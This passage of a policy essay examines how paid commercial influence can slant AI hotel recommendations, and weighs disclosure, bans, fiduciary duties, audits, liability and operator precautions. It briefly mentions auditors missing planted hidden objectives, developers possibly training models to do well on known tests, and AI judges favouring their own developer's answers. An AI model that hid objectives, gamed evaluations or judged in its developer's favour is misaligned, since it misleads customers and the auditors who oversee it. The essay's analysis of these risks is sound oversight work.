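*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) proposes that regulators require critical information to flow along the chain, with a way for businesses to send problems back to the supplier best placed to fix them. Applying this to commercial influence would go well beyond existing disclosure duties. The tool owner would report Hotel A's 5% commission, the host would report any instructions it added, and the developer would report requests from its investors. A supplier already knows about its own payments, so it can report them more easily than an auditor can find them.

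The main objection comes from experiments on human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when an adviser reveals a conflict of interest. Students estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds, with suggestions from student advisers who had examined the jars closely. The estimators always earned more for accuracy. In one group the advisers did too, but in the other two they earned more when the estimate was too high. The researchers told the estimators about this conflict in only one of those two groups.

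The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results:

| Average | Shared interest | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

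Disclosure made the advice more biased, and the estimators did not discount it enough to compensate. Their typical error grew because individual estimates varied widely, even though the average estimate, shown in the last column, was almost exactly right. The increase in bias is better established than the loss to the estimators, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). However, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) also found that estimators earned less after disclosure, in a later experiment with Pittsburgh house prices.

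Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, suggest two reasons why disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In one experiment, some advisers recommended the worse of two prize draws because they would gain from it. The share of people who followed this advice rose from 52% without disclosure to 81% when the adviser disclosed the conflict, even though disclosure made them trust the advice less. Many seem to have worried that refusing would look like an accusation.

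These two effects may be weaker in software, because a customer is less likely to worry about offending a booking assistant, and the assistant in the book experiment used much the same persuasion with or without labels. A hotel's marketing staff could still respond to a "Sponsored" label by writing a pushier description.

Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect or could face penalties. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory. In one experiment, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was a lie, which later feedback exposed. In another, investors could choose to impose a penalty that automatically punished bad advisers. A real doctor who favours a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe it is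 the best one, and her patient can't prove otherwise. Cain worked on the original experiments and has a position to defend, but his objection rests on design details that anyone can check.

An operator can make better use of a disclosure than a patient can. Once the tool owner reveals Hotel A's commission, the agency can reorder the list and measure the effect, while the customer sees only one answer. This is a good reason to give operators the payment details as well as showing customers a label.

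### What registers of payments to doctors changed

In 2009, Massachusetts introduced a policy of disclosing drug companies' payments to doctors. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared prescriptions by 5,730 doctors in five states over 48 months. After the policy began, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs than doctors in the other states. The decline started before the state released any data, so patients reading the register could not have caused it. Some doctors may have changed what they prescribed to avoid appearing biased.

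UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports a decline of about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions, and no significant change among the doctors who received the most money. Its headline says high prescribers were unaffected, but the study's abstract says they drove the decline. The article describes slightly fewer drugs and doctors than the abstract, so it may be based on an earlier version of the study.

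Other research gives widely varying estimates of how disclosure laws affect prescribing. INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020) reports that prescriptions of certain branded drugs fell by 31 to 56% under the Massachusetts law. Prescriptions of generic drugs in the same classes also fell, by 25 to 33%, so something besides the payments may have changed. Medical Economics reports that branded prescribing fell by only 0.8 percentage points in Maine, which passed a law in 2004.

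The United States has published industry payments to doctors nationally since 2014, but patients rarely look at them. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys in which fewer than 5% of adults knew about their doctor's payments or had used the website. The researchers also surveyed 1,388 people before and after the national register opened. In states that had no register before, people's trust in their own doctors fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, relative to states that already had one. Trust fell whether or not people knew their doctor had received a payment. A register of AI commissions might likewise reduce trust in a hotel search that takes no commissions.

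The national register seems to have affected companies more than patients. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, found that the Act reduced what four large drug companies spent on doctors' meals, but their main analysis showed no clear effect on travel payments. They cite an official estimate that compliance costs the industry $180 million a year. When the government extended the register to practitioners such as specialist nurses, the generic share of their prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors', according to *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*.

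These results partly answer the objection from the coin jars. Disclosure can work even if hardly anyone reads it, because the people it names may change their behaviour. But the company behind a hotel search may have less reason to change than a doctor with a personal reputation to protect, because few customers know the company's name. If doctors who receive large payments do not respond to disclosure, a tool owner that depends on commissions may not either.

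### Keeping payment away from the answer

A ban on paid influence would remove the commercial motive, so customers would not have to correct for it. The January 2026 essay *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, favours requiring disclosure of paid endorsements and banning advertisements for dangerous products such as cigarettes. A stricter rule would allow advertisements beside an answer but prohibit any payment that affects the answer itself.

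Medicine has tried something similar. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied 19 American medical centres that restricted visits from drug-company salespeople. The promoted drugs' average market share fell by 1.67 percentage points, from 19.3%. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that limited gifts, restricted access to their buildings and set up enforcement, but at only one of the eight that lacked at least one of these measures. The centres chose their own policies, so the stricter ones may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a ban without enforcement achieves little.

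Companies can also disguise a payment. Hotel A could stop paying for its place in the list and buy "marketing services" from the tool owner instead. A ban on all commissions would be harder to evade, but it would also cut off funding for many hotel searches.

A fixed fee might solve part of this problem. With a 5% commission, the tool owner earns €17 from a €340 stay and €12 from a €240 stay, so it has a reason to favour the more expensive hotel. If every hotel paid €15 per booking, that reason would disappear. The tool owner would still gain nothing from hotels that refused to pay, so a rule requiring fixed fees would also have to stop the owner from leaving those hotels out.

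### A duty of loyalty to the user

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, offers a more general approach in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). The law requires a fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, to act in the interests of the people who rely on them. Balkin argues that online companies that invite users' trust and collect their personal information should have similar but narrower duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. A company could still earn money from advertising, but it could not win people's trust and then use their information against them.

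A duty of loyalty could cover methods that a ban on commissions would miss. If the assistant learned that a customer was exhausted and used this to push a more expensive hotel, she could complain about the manipulation without finding evidence that anyone had paid for it.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen question whether such a duty can work. The directors of a company such as Facebook already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and its revenue depends on collecting data and showing ads. They doubt that such a company could also be loyal to its users in any meaningful sense. They warn that a vague duty might make these companies look trustworthy and weaken support for stronger measures, such as changing their business models or breaking them up.

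Balkin replied in 2020 that a duty to shareholders does not permit a company to break the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. He also argued that governments could adopt such a duty alongside stronger competition law. He answers the point about conflicting duties better than the point about revenue. If a company earns most of its money by influencing users, courts would repeatedly have to decide how much influence is disloyal.

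The customer deals with the agency, but the developer may have caused the slant in the model's recommendations. A duty on the agency alone would make it responsible for training it cannot see. A duty on the developer would protect the customer better, but she would have to show that the developer's conduct had harmed her. If Hotels A and B suit her equally well, a paid preference for Hotel A may not be disloyal to her, even though Hotel B loses the booking.

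### Audits with deep access

An outside auditor with access to the model's weights, training data and internal records could look for preferences that the developer has missed or hidden. In the 2025 auditing game, only the teams with the weights and training data succeeded. An auditor could protect trade secrets by working on the developer's premises and publishing only the conclusions.

Auditors may have conflicts of interest themselves. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company, and failed to correct or expose reports that overstated profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Cain notes that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the financial crisis, because the firms whose bonds they rated could hire and fire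 them.

A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditors, paying them from a fee on all developers, and banning them from consulting for the companies they audit. This would not make the audits more accurate. Investigators still miss many planted objectives, and someone else would have to check the tool owner's list.

### Liability for the party best able to prevent harm

Under a liability rule, a company pays for harm that it could have prevented at reasonable cost, so it has a reason to look for problems before anyone complains. Brown describes the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy as a possible model. In it, the government proposed to ask more of the "most capable and best-positioned actors", stop software makers from using contracts to escape liability, and protect those that had taken reasonable precautions. Under similar rules, a host could be liable for adding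 a hidden instruction, whatever its standard terms said.

A court first has to identify the responsible company, which may be impossible when several companies shaped the answer. On the legal scholarship website Jotwell, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper lists some older legal solutions. Under joint and several liability, for example, a customer can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies, which can then seek contributions from the others.

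That would help the customer, but she would probably sue the agency because it is the only company she knows. A small agency might then have to pay for a developer's mistake and pursue the developer in another country. Protecting operators that take reasonable precautions, such as running paired tests and keeping logs, would reduce this risk. But large companies can afford such precautions more easily, and the review warns that rules aimed at the biggest firms may protect them from new competitors.

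Access to evidence matters as much as the choice of defendant. A proposed EU directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. An AI system that recommends hotels would probably not have counted as high-risk. Even with the evidence, few people would sue over a hotel that was slightly worse than the best one, so a regulator or consumer group would have to act for all the customers.

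### Competition between suppliers

If operators can change suppliers easily, a developer that slants its model risks losing business. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used another coin-jar experiment to study advisers with conflicts of interest, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Companies already compete partly on trust, as Anthropic does by promising to keep advertising out of Claude.

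However, buyers can punish only the slants they notice. The agency's customers might return even after the assistant had sent them to a slightly worse hotel, and other developers' models might favour the same chain. Published paired tests of many models would help buyers compare them, although developers could train their models to do well on a test they know. Competition also depends on enough suppliers, and Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI supply chains are consolidating around a few large providers.

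### What operators can do now

The travel agency can take several precautions without waiting for new laws.

| Measure | Influence it addresses | Cost to a small operator |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Undisclosed suppliers, commissions and changes | Legal fees; large suppliers may refuse |
| Fixed model version | Announced updates that change recommendations | Little at first, then new tests when the version retires |
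| Control over connected tools | Paid order, slogans and unwanted services | A few days of programming |
| Second supplier | Preferences or failures specific to one model | Two integrations to maintain and test |
| Independent evaluation tools | A judge that favours its own developer | Mostly staff time |

A useful contract would require reports of commissions by hotel and rate, and perhaps 30 days' notice of changes. It would also name the base model, every company that had retrained it, and the subcontractors that handle requests. A "flow-down" clause would require each supplier to demand the same information from its own suppliers, which could help the agency learn about companies it doesn't pay directly. The agency should also ask for permission to test the service and the right to leave without penalty if a supplier breaks these terms. Brown notes that small businesses may lack the power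 to manage such risks alone, so several agencies might do better to negotiate together through a trade association.

If the agency chooses a dated model version instead of a name that always points to the newest one, ordinary updates won't reach its customers without warning. Choosing a version doesn't prove that the host is running it, however. The agency could gain more control by running an open model itself, but it would need suitable machines and people to maintain them.

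Connected tools are easier to control. The agency can allow only services it has chosen, remove slogans and shuffle the hotels before the model reads them. Hotel A would then appear in each position equally often, so it would gain nothing by paying for first place. Shuffling cannot restore a hotel the tool owner left out, so the agency should sometimes compare the list with a second hotel search.

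A second model gives the agency a comparison as well as a backup. If one model recommends chain X much more often than the other for the same requests, the agency knows where to run a paired test. Two products built on the same base model would be a poor choice, because they could share its preferences. An experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe suggests that a second opinion may also help customers, but only under nearly ideal conditions. People gave a biased adviser less weight when they received clearly biased and unbiased advice at the same time, with both labelled correctly. The agency cannot promise that its second model is unbiased, so it should not present that model to customers as neutral.

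The agency should also avoid using a developer's model to judge that developer's answers, since Claude Code and Codex have both favoured answers labelled as their own developer's. It could use a judge from another developer and have a person check a sample. Detecting a rise from 35% to 38% would take about 8,000 answers, which would cost about €80 at one cent each. Writing varied requests and investigating the results would cost far more.

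### How far governments had gone by December 2026

US federal agencies now ask for some of this information when they buy AI. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees their spending, told them to write the "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles from Trump's July 2025 order into contracts for language models. It also told them to get documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies from vendors. These terms might cover a false statement about a hotel, but they do not require a vendor to reveal that the hotel paid for a recommendation.

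Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and California has provided for a register of AI auditors. The register may help an operator find an auditor, but being listed does not require an auditor to look for commissions. The Illinois audits would help the travel agency only if they covered the model's commercial preferences, which an audit of a developer's safety procedures would normally leave out.

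President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. Neither the accord nor the other three measures appear to address payments for recommendations. An auditor who already had a developer's weights and training data could test whether the model favours particular companies at modest extra cost, if a law or contract required it.
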